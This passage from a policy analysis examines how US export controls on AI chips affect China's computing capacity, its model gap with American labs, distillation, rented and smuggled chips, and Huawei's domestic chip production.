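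China may have sites larger than Horinger. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, Global Times (Li, 2026) describes Sugon's system in Zhengzhou as the country's first fully domestic cluster of 100,000 AI cards. The number of cards does not show how fast they are, so the system cannot be compared directly with Horinger. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that figures for Chinese clusters are lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

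### The gap between models

Estimates of the American lead in models are less precise. Wang estimates six to nine months, and the AI Futures Project three to six. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says "several months or more". Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American labs try to stop Chinese developers from learning from their models.

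The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold gap in hardware takes a little over two years to close. Horinger trails the largest American sites by roughly the same amount of time.

Chinese models are closer partly because a final training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were the most capable models available when they came out. If all of Horinger could work as one cluster at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

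RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and has less room to experiment. Export controls may therefore have a large effect on China's AI industry before they make much difference to its best model.

Chinese companies also benefit from chips they bought before the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the investment company that owns DeepSeek, had 1,000 AI chips by 2019 and then built two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time. Export controls don't remove chips already in China, so their effect grows as those chips age.

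#### Better methods

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get better results from the same amount of computation, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. If such methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a fifth every year, a developer with a seventh of its rival's computing power could match the rival's model about 15 months later, provided it learned the methods too. It could catch up sooner by devoting a larger share of its chips to one training run.

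Some of these methods spread through papers and through engineers who change jobs. Many Chinese companies also publish their models, so competitors can study a design without repeating all the experiments behind it. In DigiChina, Martin Chorzempa calls Chinese labs "fast followers". Open publication can help a follower stay close, but it is less useful for taking the lead, which requires discovering new methods.

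Those discoveries require computing power. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test many ideas to find a few that work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the total for all of China. OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year for research and training, and half of the year-end total would be about ten times Horinger's current capacity. Chinese researchers can't run nearly as many experiments at that scale, even if one of their companies has enough computing power for a large final run.

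#### American models' outputs and rented chips

Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 2 billion tokens in total, would cost $30,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on them would take fewer than 10²¹ operations.

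Distillation can pass on skills, such as how to solve a programming problem, without the trial and error that produced them. But it works only while the developer has access to the stronger model, and it helps less with problems that the stronger model can't solve. In May 2026 Anthropic called for action to disrupt Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Anthropic sells models that compete with those companies' models, so it has a commercial interest as well as a security argument.

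Renting chips abroad probably also narrowed the model gap, because it let Chinese companies train on hardware they couldn't import. Estimates of China's installed capacity don't include this computing. The November 2026 rule on remote access came too late to affect models released by then.

The effects of these factors are hard to separate, since a single Chinese model may depend on all of them. The model gap also measures only part of what computing power provides. Two countries could have equally good models while one ran seven times as many copies, answering more customers' questions and testing more research ideas. Parrack argues that this advantage grows as AI improves, because AI can do more of the research. China could offset some of this advantage by pooling chips from many companies, but its mix of chip types and software would make that difficult.

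### Three views of the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that they hold China back where it matters most, by limiting how much computing its AI companies can do. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that Huawei "has hit a ceiling it is struggling to break through" because SMIC lacks advanced equipment. It projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027. Supporters attribute China's good models to skilled engineers and gaps in enforcement, and argue that the engineers would do even better with more chips.

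The controls also make computing more expensive. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for it than they would without sanctions. The same analysis cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If both figures are right, American companies would have added 6.4 times as much computing power that year, close to the overall gap.

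On these figures, lower spending accounts for more of the gap than higher prices, which weakens the case that the controls alone are responsible. Brookings says Chinese labs, especially startups, are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But chip shortages also reduce spending. Tencent spent less than it wanted in 2025 because it couldn't buy the processors, and a company with too few chips has less to sell.

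Critics reply that the controls sped up China's self-reliance. Chinese AI companies had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could buy Nvidia chips. The restrictions gave Chinese chip designers customers and revenue, and gave officials a reason to support them. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Nvidia stood to gain from fewer restrictions, and the production estimates do not support his description.

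But the argument does not depend on Huawei having caught up. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. It describes a future in which AI developers around the world build on Chinese rather than American technology. Paul Triolo's comparison of the 2021 and new plans in DigiChina is more cautious. He notes that the 2021 plan came before the most sweeping controls, and finds "unprecedented emphasis on self-reliance" in the new one.

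A third view is that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, calls it "long-pursued" in the same forum, and the analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that the new electronics plan was in line with earlier ones. If this view is right, selling Nvidia chips to China will not keep it dependent on them. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that H200 sales help Chinese companies in the short term without achieving the policy's stated aim.

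### What the evidence shows

Chinese policy before 2022 supports the third view. The Big Fund and its self-sufficiency targets came years before the AI chip controls, and Huawei introduced CANN a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List. Policies from 2019 onwards are weaker evidence, because by then officials had seen how such a listing could harm a leading company.

Policy alone did not produce enough chips, and China missed its 2020 self-sufficiency target by a wide margin. The government had ambition and money, but the country's chipmakers lacked advanced factories and customers who needed their products. The promise of "extraordinary measures" is new in the 2026 Plan. The controls therefore seem to have made an existing policy more urgent.

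Chinese companies' purchases suggest that they would have switched to domestic chips slowly if they had been free to choose. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese developers preferred Western chips when they could get them. According to IFP, an American think tank, three Chinese companies had placed more than $16 billion in orders for the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately made weaker than its best products. Buyers on the grey market sometimes paid 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price for restricted chips.

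The sequence of rules provides a closer test. The table shows what Chinese companies turned to after each change.

| US measure | What Chinese companies bought next |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first limits on AI chips | Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
| October 2023: tighter limits | Nvidia's H20 |
| April 2025: licence requirement for the H20 | Smuggled Nvidia chips and more Huawei chips |
| January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200 | More domestic chips, and some H200s |

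The first two rules mainly moved buyers from one Nvidia chip to another. After H20 sales stopped, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power. TrendForce also projects that domestic chips' market share will rise.

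Some of the growth in Chinese chipmakers' domestic sales came from China's own restrictions, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and limited imports of the H200. The table is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that tighter American controls help Chinese chipmakers. Beijing's steps fit the view that it wants self-reliance whether or not American chips are available, but the table can't show whether it would have taken them if Washington had never restricted chips.

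Statements by Chinese developers support the case that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei still couldn't meet demand for its AI chips in China in September 2026. Companies everywhere complain about scarce AI chips, although American companies can at least buy the best ones, so these statements alone do not measure the effect of the controls.

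Domestic hardware also shows signs of progress. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems. If Meituan's account is accurate, a company other than a chipmaker can now train a large model on Chinese hardware. This supports the view that restrictions have pushed developers to adapt, though it doesn't show that the training was as cheap or as fast as it would have been on Nvidia's chips.

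Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. Limits on Nvidia chips create customers for Huawei and probably sped up China's move to domestic chips. Limits on lithography machines and HBM have kept domestic production small by reducing the number of chips Huawei can make. Because Huawei can't meet demand even now, the limits on machines and memory restrict its sales more than competition from Nvidia does.

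The November 2026 rule on rented chips will provide another test. In an interview reported by Huamani and Rugaber, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed". If rented chips were important, the model gap should widen during 2027 as Chinese companies lose access to them. If the gap stays the same, either better methods and domestic chips made up the difference, or the companies found other ways to use American hardware. Researchers would need better data on smuggling and cloud use to tell which.
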